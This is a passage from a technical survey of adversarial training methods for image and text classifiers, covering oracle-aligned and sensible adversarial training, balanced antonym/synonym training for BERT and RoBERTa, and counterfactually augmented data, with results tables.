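Ordinary TRADES would set the target for the clipped image at 0.90 frog and 0.05 deer. The mixture gives frog a lower probability but still favours it. Even if the network were certain that the larger edit showed a deer, the target would be 0.72 frog and 0.24 deer. At $\alpha=0.8$, the target can favour a new class only if that class was already within 25 percentage points of the original on the clean image. For any image that the network classifies confidently, the method lowers the original class's target probability but keeps it the highest.

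### Results and ablations

Addepalli and colleagues compared the method mainly with AWP, the strongest earlier method in their tests. They tuned the earlier methods for a clean accuracy of about 80% on CIFAR-10 with the small ResNet, which for AWP meant training at 8/255. For 16/255, their preferred test combines two attacks that don't use gradients, because such attacks rarely change what an image appears to show. Each cell gives AWP first, then the new method:

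| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack at 8/255 | Under gradient-free attacks at 16/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.47% → 80.24% | 49.87% → 50.88% | 27.20% → 29.56% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36% → 85.32% | 56.17% → 58.04% | 30.87% → 35.31% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 62.73% → 65.73% | 29.59% → 30.35% | 14.96% → 17.15% |

Training took 7 hours 16 minutes on one graphics processor, slightly less than AWP's 7 hours 27 minutes, partly because the early attacks use fewer steps. No one had to label or edit any images.

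The improvement over ordinary training at 16/255 is much larger than these differences, at least in clean accuracy. The new method exceeds PGD training at that bound by 15 points on clean images (80.24% against 64.93%) and trails it by 4 under GAMA at 16/255 (22.73% against 26.73%). But most of the gain from changing the training seems to come from raising the bound gradually, as experiments that removed parts of the method show:

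| Version, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Under GAMA at 8/255 | Under GAMA at 16/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% |
| Without the perceptual distance | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% |
| Without the mixture (α = 1) | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% |
| Without either | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% |
| Without either, bound fixed at 16/255 | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% |

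Raising the bound gradually gained 5.5 points of clean accuracy, and the two parts intended to follow the oracle together gained 3.1. These differences are real, since clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.17 points over three training runs, but their cause is less certain. A mixed target relaxes the training requirement, and clipping a larger edit weakens the attack, as Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge. Either could raise clean accuracy without making the network better at detecting a change of class.

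The last column is also hard to interpret because the test always counts the original label as correct. GAMA uses gradients, so some of its images at 16/255 may really have changed class. A higher score can therefore mean fewer sensitivity errors or more invariance errors. Removing the perceptual distance and the mixture raised the score, as expected if those parts had made the network more likely to change its prediction. However, the full method also scores about 3 points higher than AWP here, and the test doesn't measure how many of those extra "correct" answers a person would accept.

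Addepalli and colleagues offer one indirect check. In the examples they inspected, high-contrast images kept their apparent class under large edits, while low-contrast images changed class at smaller bounds. The new method's advantage over AWP grew with contrast, so it was larger where the original label was more likely to still be correct. They used a formula to group the images by contrast and did not ask people what the attacked images showed.

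### Sensible adversarial training

Kim and Wang keep the original label but restrict the attack. In their theory, an attack may not cross the boundary of the Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable class for each input. The attack also does not change any image that this classifier gets wrong. They prove that the Bayes classifier is then the best solution. In the square, this restores the boundary to 0.5 and removes the 8% clean error, while the ordinary robust error rises from 16% to 20%.

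Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real images, so the training algorithm uses the current network in its place. It runs PGD one step at a time and checks the probability of the correct label after each step. If the probability falls below a threshold $c$, usually between 0.5 and 1, the algorithm goes back one step and stops. For instance, if $c=0.7$ and the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.88, 0.76 and then 0.61, the algorithm trains on the image at 0.76. It does not alter images that the network already misclassifies. Setting $c$ to 0 gives nearly ordinary PGD training, and setting it to 1 gives training without attacks.

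This check needs no extra pass through the network, and stopping early can save time. On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255, Kim and Wang report:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---:|---:|
| MART | 83.62% | 55.81% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.40% |
| MMA | 88.59% | 43.90% |
| IAAT | 89.55% | 50.04% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 90.96% | 49.14% |

Compared with TRADES, the method gained 6 points of clean accuracy and lost 6 under attack. MART is a variant of TRADES that treats misclassified images differently, and the other two adapt the bound to each image. The accuracies under attack are probably too high to compare with AutoAttack results. When Addepalli and colleagues tested their own network, it classified 50.88% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 55.37% under 50-step PGD with 1,000 random restarts.

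The clearest advantage appeared in small networks. Ordinary adversarial training can make such a network collapse, giving every input the same label. The smallest CIFAR-10 network did this at all three learning rates Kim and Wang tried. With the new method and $c=0.1$, its accuracy was 57.9% on clean inputs and 25.9% under attack. At $c=0.7$ the figures were 67.4% and 0.7%, so there the network avoided collapse mainly by losing robustness.

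Restricting the attack avoids training the network on some wrong labels, but it doesn't teach the network the right ones. If the attack turns the frog into a deer, this method can at most leave that image out of training.

### When the network replaces the oracle

Both methods depend on the network's prediction changing when an image changes class, but an excessively invariant network's prediction can stay the same. Suppose an edit turns a "3" into a "5" and the network still gives "3" a probability of 0.9. Sensible adversarial training finds no boundary crossing, so it continues the attack and trains the network to answer "3". In the mixture, the prediction at the larger bound is also "3", so the target hardly differs from the old label. Either method may therefore strengthen the error it was supposed to prevent.

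The network's prediction can also change when the true class has not, as when invisible noise changes it from "frog" to "deer". Sensible adversarial training treats this sensitivity error as a class boundary and stops perturbing the image there, which may account for part of the robustness it loses.

The perceptual distance has the same weakness as the mixture, because Addepalli and colleagues compute it from the network's own activations. They state a theorem that a large enough $\lambda$ guarantees a label-preserving attack. The proof assumes that a robust network's activations change clearly when an image changes class. Recognisable metamers make this assumption more plausible, but it may not hold for an excessively invariant network, which can give similar activations to images of different classes.

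Kim and Wang's MNIST result suggests that the problem is real. Their network classified 99.51% of clean digits correctly, and for 91.74% of digits, PGD found no edit within an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.3 that changed the correct prediction. Yet Tramèr and colleagues' program had found edits within the same bound that changed the label people gave to 21 of 100 digits. If PGD missed few successful attacks and those 100 digits are typical, the network must keep its original prediction for at least 13% of digits after an edit that changes the human label.

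This is an inference from two separate experiments, but Kim and Wang's account of their loss supports it. The loss is lowest when the network confidently predicts the original label throughout the full bound. It therefore pushes a network with enough capacity towards the solution that ordinary adversarial training would produce, including on images that have changed class.

Neither paper reports the direct test, although the human-labelled digits include edits at exactly the bound that Kim and Wang used. For colour photographs, the label-flipping images that Yeats and colleagues generated in 2024 could be used for a similar test once people had checked them. Adding human-labelled examples during training, as Rauter and colleagues did with edited digits, would also give both methods the outside information they lack.

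### Other ways to adapt the bound

Several related methods give each image its own perturbation bound. IAAT (2019) searches for a bound within which PGD cannot make the network misclassify the image. MMA (2020) aims to increase each correctly classified image's distance from the decision boundary, up to a set maximum. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes customized adversarial training, which raises an image's bound until an attack succeeds and smooths its label according to the size of the bound. Smoothing reduces the weight on the original label, somewhat like the mixture in Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, but ordinary smoothing spreads that weight over all the other classes, so it cannot indicate which one the image now shows.

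All three methods give each image its own bound, but they set that bound according to when the network misclassifies the image. They too would therefore allow an attack to continue past a change in the image's true class that the network does not detect.

Newer work on large bounds has not removed this limitation. *SORA* adapts the attack's step size but keeps the original label. At 16/255, its clean accuracy was 67.66%, compared with 61.20% for N-FGSM, but its accuracy under PGD was slightly lower, at 27.12% against 29.23%. As of late 2026, no one seems to have published results for any method with adaptive bounds, tested on images relabelled by people.

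## Balanced adversarial training for text classifiers

Adversarial training on images with large perturbation bounds lacks outside information about when an edit has changed the label. For text, a dictionary provides much of this information. Replacing a word with its antonym often changes a sentence's meaning, so a program can generate thousands of label-changing edits. In 2022, Chen and colleagues combined such edits with synonym swaps in a method they call Balanced Adversarial Training. It reduced the success of antonym attacks by a third to two thirds with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but the resulting models remained much more vulnerable to synonym attacks than models trained against synonyms alone.

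### One question edited in two ways

The experiments use BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models that developers fine-tune as classifiers. In one task, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), the model decides whether two questions are duplicates. BERT correctly judged "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" to be a duplicate of "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" Changing one word of the first question then produced an error of each kind:

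| Edit | Correct label | BERT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | duplicate | duplicate, 92.2% |
| "digital" → "digitized" (fickle attack) | duplicate | not duplicate, 92.3% |
| "difference" → "sameness" (obstinate attack) | not duplicate | duplicate, 97.6% |

The synonym attack can replace every word in a sentence, but the antonym attack only one. A sentence with five synonyms is therefore farther from the original, measured by the number of changed words, than a sentence with one antonym, although only the antonym changes the meaning. Pixel norms are misaligned with the oracle in the same way.

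Label-changing edits are easier to automate for text than for images because words have antonyms, which a program can look up in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Pixels have no opposites, so Tramèr and colleagues needed a slow search to make such edits to images of digits.

Whether an antonym changes the correct label depends on the task and the original label. In MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Chen and colleagues excluded the "neither" examples from the antonym attack because an antonym may not change their label. On QQP, they attacked only duplicate questions because changing one word is unlikely to make two different questions duplicates.

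### Defences built on synonyms

Most defences for text train on synonyms alone. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces the words in each training sentence, choosing from up to 100 related words for each. At test time, it classifies many random rewrites of the input and takes a vote. A theorem bounds how far synonym swaps can shift that vote. If 90% of the rewrites of a film review are classified as positive and swaps can shift this share by at most 30 percentage points, at least 60% will still be positive, so no synonym attack can change the result.

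On film reviews from the website IMDB, BERT with this method had a guaranteed accuracy of 87.35%. An ordinary BERT scored only 20.1% under one synonym attack. Formally, the guarantee is

$$f(x')=f(x)=y\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ that the synonym list allows.}$$

The formula contains no oracle, so the synonym list has to be correct. Ye and colleagues adjust their word vectors to keep antonyms far apart, but the method would treat any antonym left on the list as a harmless change. The size of the list also matters, much as the perturbation bound does for images. With a simpler network, raising the limit from 100 related words to 1,000 lowered clean accuracy from 88.1% to 67.5%. Newer certified defences, such as *S-GBT* (2026), also define robustness as an unchanged prediction under every allowed synonym swap.

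The other baseline, A2T, is a faster version of ordinary adversarial training. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, use the gradient of the loss to find the words most important to the current model's prediction, and replace them with synonyms until the prediction changes. They attack about a fifth of the training set before each pass, then train on the altered sentences, with their labels unchanged, alongside the originals. Attacking 1,000 film reviews this way took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for an earlier attack.

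### The trade-off under SAFER

Chen and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with SAFER for 15 epochs and attacked it after each one. The synonym attack's success rate fell from about 37% to 11%, but the antonym attack's rose from about 57% to 63%. For RoBERTa, synonym success fell from 31% to 10% and antonym success rose from 56% to 67%. BERT's clean accuracy barely changed, so someone who tested only clean accuracy and synonym attacks would have missed the increased vulnerability to antonym attacks.

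Smaller training batches worsened the trade-off: synonym success fell further and antonym success rose further. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models overfit the synonym examples. Smaller batches also mean more updates in the same number of passes through the data, so longer training may explain some of the effect.

Another label-changing edit adds "not" to a verb or removes it. On QQP, SAFER training made models more vulnerable to this edit as well. On MNLI there was no significant trade-off, so the harm depends on both the edit and the task.

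The trade-off also depends on the defence. On MNLI, A2T lowered the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 37% to 22% but left that of antonym attacks almost unchanged, at 56.5% compared with 57.5% without A2T. On QQP it lowered both rates, and the antonym rate fell from 45% to 36%. For RoBERTa, the antonym rate rose by only one or two points. Chen and colleagues present the trade-off as a risk of synonym-based defences in general, but their results show it clearly only for SAFER.

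Earlier tests on edits written by people had suggested the same trade-off. *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) tested FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that perturbs a model's internal word vectors instead of the words, on contrast sets, which are test examples that people have edited slightly to change the label. On film reviews, FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy under synonym attack from 88.7% to 91.9% but lowered its contrast-set accuracy from 89.8% to 87.7%. On SNLI, a task like MNLI, BERT gained 7.5 points under attack and lost 1.6 on the contrast set. RoBERTa lost less than one point on either contrast set. The trade-off therefore does not depend on automatic antonym swaps, although it was smaller here.

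### The pairwise and triplet losses

Balanced Adversarial Training adds a contrastive loss like the one Qin and colleagues tried on images. For each training sentence $x$, a program makes one version with synonyms, $x_f$, and one with an antonym, $x_o$. The loss pulls the representation of $x_f$ towards that of $x$ and pushes the representation of $x_o$ away from it. The program picks the swaps at random instead of searching for ones that fool the model. This takes less computation, but the model still has to process up to three versions of each sentence.

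Let $d$ be the distance between two representations and $m$ a margin. The pairwise loss treats the two edits separately:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pair}}=-\log p_y(x)+\alpha\,d(x,x_f)+\beta\max\big(0,\;m-d(x,x_o)\big).$$

The triplet loss compares them:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{triplet}}=-\log p_y(x)+\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x_f)+m-d(x,x_o)\big).$$

The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of each term. (The paper omits the minus sign before the logarithm and describes $d$ as cosine similarity. The formulas work as intended only if $d$ is a distance, such as one minus the similarity.)

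Chen and colleagues state that $d$ ranges from 0 to 1, and they set the margin to 1 because it worked best. The table shows the contrastive part of each loss, with all weights equal to 1, at that margin and at a smaller one:

| Synonym distance | Antonym distance | Pairwise, m = 1 | Triplet, m = 1 | Pairwise, m = 0.5 | Triplet, m = 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 | 0.2 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
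| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.1 + 1 − 0.8 = 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The margin $m$ in a triplet loss normally sets how large the gap between the two distances must be for the penalty to reach zero. At $m=0.5$, the penalty is zero once the antonym version is at least 0.5 farther from the original sentence than the synonym version is. At $m=1$, it is zero only if the synonym distance is exactly 0 and the antonym distance exactly 1, so it stays positive for almost every sentence.

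This also makes the triplet loss equal to the pairwise loss with $\alpha=\beta=\lambda$, because neither maximum has any effect when distances stay between 0 and 1 and the margin is 1. Any difference between their results must then come from the weights, other training settings or chance, not from comparing the edits jointly instead of separately.

Neither loss uses the new label of the antonym version, so training pushes its representation away from the original's without indicating which class it now belongs to. The attack success rate doesn't measure whether the model predicts the new class correctly, because it counts only unchanged predictions. If an antonym turns an entailment into a contradiction and the model predicts "neither", the attack counts as a failure even though the prediction is wrong.

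As expected, raising $\alpha$ with $\beta$ fixed at 1 made antonym attacks on BERT more successful, and raising $\beta$ with $\alpha$ fixed made synonym attacks slightly more successful. The best pairwise setting for BERT on MNLI was $\alpha=1.0$ and $\beta=1.2$. With these weights, the penalty for the first row of the table is $0.2+1.2\times0.7=1.04$. Raising $\lambda$ in the triplet loss lowered clean accuracy.

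### Results on four tasks

On MNLI, both versions greatly reduced antonym success and moderately reduced synonym success:

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Antonym attack success | Synonym attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4% | 56.5% | 21.7% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 63.3% | 10.6% |
| BERT, balanced, pairwise | 84.0% | 35.5% | 26.7% |
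| BERT, balanced, triplet | 84.7% | 34.3% | 25.7% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 55.9% | 30.9% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0% | 56.8% | 19.8% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 67.2% | 10.0% |
| RoBERTa, balanced, pairwise | 87.2% | 38.7% | 27.3% |
| RoBERTa, balanced, triplet | 87.4% | 33.0% | 27.5% |

On QQP, antonym success fell by half or more:

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Antonym attack success | Synonym attack success |
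|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, ordinary | 90.8% | 44.9% | 21.2% |
| BERT, A2T | 90.7% | 36.3% | 14.7% |
| BERT, SAFER | 90.9% | 50.1% | 4.8% |
| BERT, balanced, pairwise | 90.3% | 22.5% | 16.0% |
| BERT, balanced, triplet | 90.8% | 16.2% | 15.7% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 91.2% | 40.5% | 18.9% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 91.1% | 42.4% | 13.0% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 91.3% | 46.1% | 4.9% |
| RoBERTa, balanced, pairwise | 90.2% | 15.3% | 16.6% |
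| RoBERTa, balanced, triplet | 91.0% | 13.0% | 16.9% |

Most figures are averages over three runs. The antonym results typically vary by one or two points between runs, and the improvements are far larger than that. Balanced adversarial training made models more resistant to both antonym and synonym attacks than ordinary training did. If it had merely made them more sensitive to every edit, they would have resisted antonym attacks but done worse against synonyms.

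BERT showed the same pattern on two more tasks. On SNLI, the triplet loss lowered antonym success from 69.9% to 44.2% and synonym success from 27.5% to 15.5%. On MRPC, a smaller paraphrase task, antonym success fell from 67.8% to 45.2% and synonym success from 8.2% to 6.6%, whereas SAFER raised antonym success to 77.2%. Batch size no longer mattered much, since with batches of 8, 16 and 32, antonym success on MNLI stayed between 31% and 35% and synonym success close to 26%.

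The price is weaker protection against synonyms. On MNLI, a synonym attack succeeded against BERT 25.7% of the time after triplet training and 10.6% after SAFER. On QQP the figures were 15.7% and 4.8%. By the weighted average that Rauter and colleagues used for digits, the two methods tie on MNLI when 34% of the attacks use antonyms:

$$0.34\times34.3+0.66\times25.7\approx0.34\times63.3+0.66\times10.6\approx28.6.$$

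When antonym attacks make up a larger share of the attacks, balanced training has the lower average attack success rate. An attacker who always uses the more effective attack also succeeds less often against balanced training (34.3%) than against SAFER (63.3%).

The comparison with SAFER isn't quite fair, however. Chen and colleagues trained the balanced models for two or three passes, while the SAFER figures match those they report after 15 passes. As SAFER training continues, synonym attacks succeed less often and antonym attacks succeed more often, so stopping it earlier would probably have narrowed both gaps.

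### What counts as a successful antonym attack

Some antonym swaps do not change the correct label, as in the earlier example about the weather. A perfect classifier would keep its answer after such a swap, and the attack would count this as a success. If the attack tries several words, it will tend to find these harmless swaps. Its success rate against a perfect classifier is therefore above zero, and a model with a lower rate must be making sensitivity errors. Chen and colleagues say that most antonym swaps change the meaning but give no count, so readers cannot tell how close RoBERTa's 13.0% on QQP is to the ideal rate.

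Synonym swaps have the opposite problem, since they can change a text's meaning. For example, replacing "race" with "competition" does so in a phrase about the human race. Some apparent sensitivity errors may therefore be correct responses, and training on such swaps teaches the model to ignore a real difference in meaning.

Training and testing also use the same word lists, with antonyms drawn from WordNet and synonyms from a shared set of word vectors. A model could do well by learning that certain pairs of words are opposites without becoming more sensitive to meaning in general. These experiments cannot rule that out, so transfer to unseen edits needs separate tests. *SCAT* (2023), which studies contrastive pretraining, warns that models trained on synonym swaps tend to overfit the synonym set used in training.

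All four tasks involve pairs of sentences, where changing one sentence easily breaks its relation to the other. Chen and colleagues also tried a single-text task, detecting toxic comments. They dropped it because attacks that added toxic words succeeded almost 100% of the time, leaving no trade-off to study. The omission is awkward because invariance errors were most common in this task.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence beyond sentence pairs. They continue pretraining RoBERTa on general text, with a loss that pulls a sentence towards a version with synonyms and pushes it away from one with antonyms and random words, then fine-tune the model on each task. Accuracy on contrast sets rose from 93.0% to 93.9% for film reviews, from 75.2% to 76.0% for SNLI and from 60.6% to 63.9% for yes-or-no questions about a passage. Accuracy under synonym attack rose by an average of half a point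 over four tasks.

These gains are much smaller than those of Balanced Adversarial Training, but people wrote the contrast sets and checked their labels. The comparison has its own weaknesses, because ordinary RoBERTa did not receive the extra pretraining and the researchers chose each model's learning rate by its score on the contrast set.

A stronger attack searches the whole vocabulary instead of a list of antonyms. *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* (2023) uses gradients to replace the most important word with one that leaves the model's output unchanged. Its success rate on test data ranged from 89% to 100% over five tasks. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was used to judge whether the meaning had changed. Many of the substitutes make no sense, such as women "doing burg" instead of yoga, and an oracle would often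 return $\bot$ for the resulting text.

Success rates from different studies are not comparable either. The antonym baseline in that study succeeded on 0.58% of MRPC test examples, compared with 67.8% for ordinary BERT in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. The two studies used different target models and different methods for choosing which words to replace. The 2023 study includes no defence, so it is unknown whether balanced training would help against the gradient attack.

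### Negated requests in dialogue

Training on antonyms and negation began with dialogue models that generate replies. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, used technical-support conversations about Ubuntu. They replaced a word with its antonym, such as "install" with "uninstall", or negated the verb, and checked whether the model still gave the reply that suited the original request.

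No correct reply to the edited request was available, so they trained the model to find the old reply less likely. If $t$ is the original reply, $s$ the original conversation and $a$ the edited one, their loss for each example is

$$-\log P(t\mid s)+\max\big(0,\;M+\log P(t\mid a)-\log P(t\mid s)\big).$$

With a margin of $M=0.1$, the second term becomes zero once the old reply is $e^{0.1}\approx1.1$ times as probable after the original conversation as after the edited one. This requirement is mild, whereas the model can almost never satisfy the margin in Balanced Adversarial Training.

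Each reply's score measures how well its technical verbs matched those of the original reply. One model scored 5.94 on ordinary conversations and 6.06 on negated ones, so it was replying as if nothing had changed. After training, its score on negated conversations fell to 5.01, as intended, and its score on ordinary ones was 6.07. Antonym training had a smaller effect, lowering the score on edited conversations from 5.85 to 5.43.

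A lower score means the reply fits the old request less well, but it may not fit the new one any better. People also compared the trained models' replies to ordinary conversations with the original model's. They preferred the negation-trained model 34% of the time and the original 41%. For the antonym-trained model, the figures were 40% and 31%. With 100 comparisons, neither difference is clear. Niu and Bansal trained on label-changing edits separately from harmless ones such as paraphrases, so their experiments do not show whether a model can learn both at once.

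### Questions that the text no longer answers

In reading comprehension, unlike in the dialogue task and the contrastive losses, the edited input has a correct answer. SQuAD2.0 includes questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer, and models learn to respond "no answer" to them. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) replaced names in answerable questions with other names of the same type. One question was about a paragraph in which the Spanish renamed Fort Caroline as San Mateo. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT still answered "San Mateo", and its confidence rose from 98% to 99%.

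The attack counts as successful only if the model becomes more confident in its old answer. It can replace up to six words and try 256 candidates at each step, and it succeeded on 54.7% of the questions for which the model gave an answer. The researchers then added edited questions labelled "no answer" to the training data. In one version they chose the new names at random, and in the other they searched for names that fooled the current model:

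| Training | Attack success | F1, answerable questions | Score, unanswerable questions | F1, all questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| With random edits | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| With searched edits | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

F1 measures the overlap between the given and correct answers. The model trained on random edits lost almost 5 points on answerable questions and gained as much on unanswerable ones, so the overall score does not show the loss. The model had become more likely to output "no answer", which alone would prevent some attacks. Training on searched edits lowered the score on answerable questions by less than one point but gave weaker protection. Results were similar on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, where training on random edits reduced attack success from 37.3% to 20.8%.

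The protection also weakens as the attacker tries more candidates. Against a model trained on random edits, the attack succeeded on 4.5% of questions with 32 candidates per step, less than a quarter of its success rate with 256. A defence that looks nearly complete against a single dictionary swap might be less effective against a longer search.

Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful attacks, a check missing from the antonym experiments. When the attack replaced names, 84% of the edited questions were well formed and either needed a different answer or had none. When it swapped other words for ones of the same grammatical type, only 51% met these criteria. The team therefore trained on name swaps.

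Here, training against invariance errors also helped with one kind of sensitivity attack, which adds a misleading sentence to the paragraph without changing the correct answer. Training on random name swaps raised F1 on a test set of such paragraphs from 66.0 to 70.3. A model that relies more on the names in a question may be less affected by a sentence about someone else. The two kinds of robustness do not always conflict, at least when both depend on the same detail.

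### Large language models

Invariance errors have persisted in much larger models. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models from that year 50 programming problems and swapped words such as "max" and "min", up to ten times in succession. They then ran each program on the tests for the original problem. On average, 46% still passed, which meant they had solved the old task, so at most 54% had adapted to the changed wording.

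The true share is probably lower, since some programs fail the tests simply because they are wrong. Between 8% and 15% of the unedited problems also went unsolved. On the other hand, a swap that did not change the task would count as a failure to adapt. Replacing the function's descriptive name with a neutral one reduced the pass rate to 34%, which suggests that the models relied on the name to recognise a familiar problem. Extended-reasoning versions of the models did no better.

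Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeated the original answer to a negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by naming Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain. Some model components suppress the original answer, while others promote a favoured alternative, such as Paris. Errors occur when this shift is too small to overturn an original answer the model was confident in.

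Their training objective therefore requires a larger shift in preference when the model was more confident in its original answer, whereas Niu and Bansal had used the same small margin for every example. The new objective reduced negation errors and damaged the models' general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did, though it still did some damage.

The nearest successor to balanced training is a method for training reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can improve them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to alter one quality that should matter in an answer, for example by making it worse, and trains the reward model to prefer the better version. It also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and trains the reward model to rate them equally, because their differences no longer matter. These two kinds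 of example correspond to antonyms and synonyms, but each comes with a target, so the reward model learns what its response should be as well as when to change it. As of late 2026, no one seems to have published results for the pairwise or triplet loss itself on large language models.

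## Whether learned sensitivity carries over to other changes

Balanced Adversarial Training used antonyms from the same dictionary for training and testing, so its results don't show whether the models would also respond to a changed number or a reversed word order. The same doubt applies to every method that trains on edited inputs, because a classifier may learn to react to the edits in its training data without learning the features that define the label.

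A classifier that is sensitive only to the kinds of edits used in training will still do well on new examples of those edits. Researchers therefore also have to test it on other kinds of label-changing edits, and on harmless edits that look like the training edits. The harmless edits are needed because a classifier can also do well on label-changing edits by treating any sign of editing as a change of label.

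### Texts rewritten by people

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little as possible. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed the description of a scene from one of the "worst" to one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Other workers rewrote one sentence of an SNLI pair so that its label changed. Researchers call the combined original and rewritten texts counterfactually augmented data.

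When a worker rewrites a review to reverse its label, any word left unchanged appears once with each label, so it no longer helps predict the label. Linear classifiers trained on the original reviews associated "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Training on the original and rewritten reviews together removed both associations. Each rewritten review took about five minutes and cost $0.65, and the whole study cost $10,778.

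The table compares training sets of equal size:

| Model and training reviews | Accuracy, original reviews | Accuracy, rewritten reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear classifier, 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| Linear classifier, 1,700 originals and their rewrites | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT, 3,400 originals | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT, 1,700 originals and their rewrites | 88.5% | 95.1% |

With only two labels, a model that classifies a review correctly but its rewritten version wrongly has made an invariance error. Training on the rewrites greatly reduced these errors in the linear classifier. BERT made fewer initially, but it still gained 9 points on rewritten reviews and lost 1.7 points on ordinary ones. It also gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points on tweets and on reviews from Amazon and Yelp, but those texts are unedited, so these gains don't measure invariance errors.

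The SNLI results suggest that learned sensitivity carries over to some changes but not others. Workers had rewritten either the first sentence of a pair (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis). BERT trained on about 3,300 pairs with rewritten premises scored 66.3% on new pairs of that kind but only 50.1% on pairs with rewritten hypotheses. BERT trained on half as many ordinary pairs scored 59.5% on the rewritten hypotheses. On rewritten premises, BERT trained on rewritten hypotheses scored 47.4%, compared with 39.7% for BERT trained on the ordinary pairs.

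### When the edits are too alike

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how training on edits can make a model less sensitive to other changes. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and a worker changes the hypothesis from "two children are eating" to "two children are drinking". The edit changes the label but leaves the number the same. A model trained on many such pairs learns to rely on verbs and ignore numbers, so it may miss a later change from "two" to "three".

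A linear model formalises this. Its inputs are robust features, which keep their relation to the label everywhere, and misleading features, which lose it at test time. All features have unit variance within each class, and the class-mean vectors, $\mu_r$ for robust features and $\mu_s$ for misleading ones, each have length 1. The edits reverse only some of the robust features, and $a$ is the share of $\|\mu_r\|^2$ that belongs to those features.

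Least-squares training on unedited data gives weights $\mu_r/3$ and $\mu_s/3$. The ideal model has weights $\mu_r/2$ on the robust features and none on the misleading ones. Training with the edits gives $\mu_{r1}/(1+a)$ on the edited features and zero on everything else, including the robust features that nobody edited. The mean squared difference from the ideal model's output at test time is then

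$$\ell_{\text{unedited}}=\frac16,\qquad \ell_{\text{edited}}=\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

If the edits cover a quarter of the robust signal, the error is 0.30, nearly twice that of a model trained without edits. At 80% coverage it is 0.06, and at full coverage it is zero. Edits help only if they cover more than half of the signal. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 77%, but their definitions imply 50%. This mistake doesn't affect their conclusion that incomplete edits can be worse than none.

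To test this, they sorted the rewritten SNLI pairs by type of edit and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, either all original or half original and half edited in one way. The table shows accuracy on each type of edited test example, averaged over five runs:

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Numbers changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
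| Originals only | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| With replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| With inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| With replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points and lowered it on negation by 14. Some of the smaller differences are within the variation between runs, but training on replaced or inserted words usually made the model worse at other edits. Training on replaced phrases did less harm, probably because that category covers many kinds of changes.

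Transfer was better on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, where training on replaced words raised accuracy on changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%. This may be because only 683 of BoolQ's 9,427 training examples were edited, compared with half of SNLI's, so the model could still learn from the many unedited examples about features that the edits did not change.

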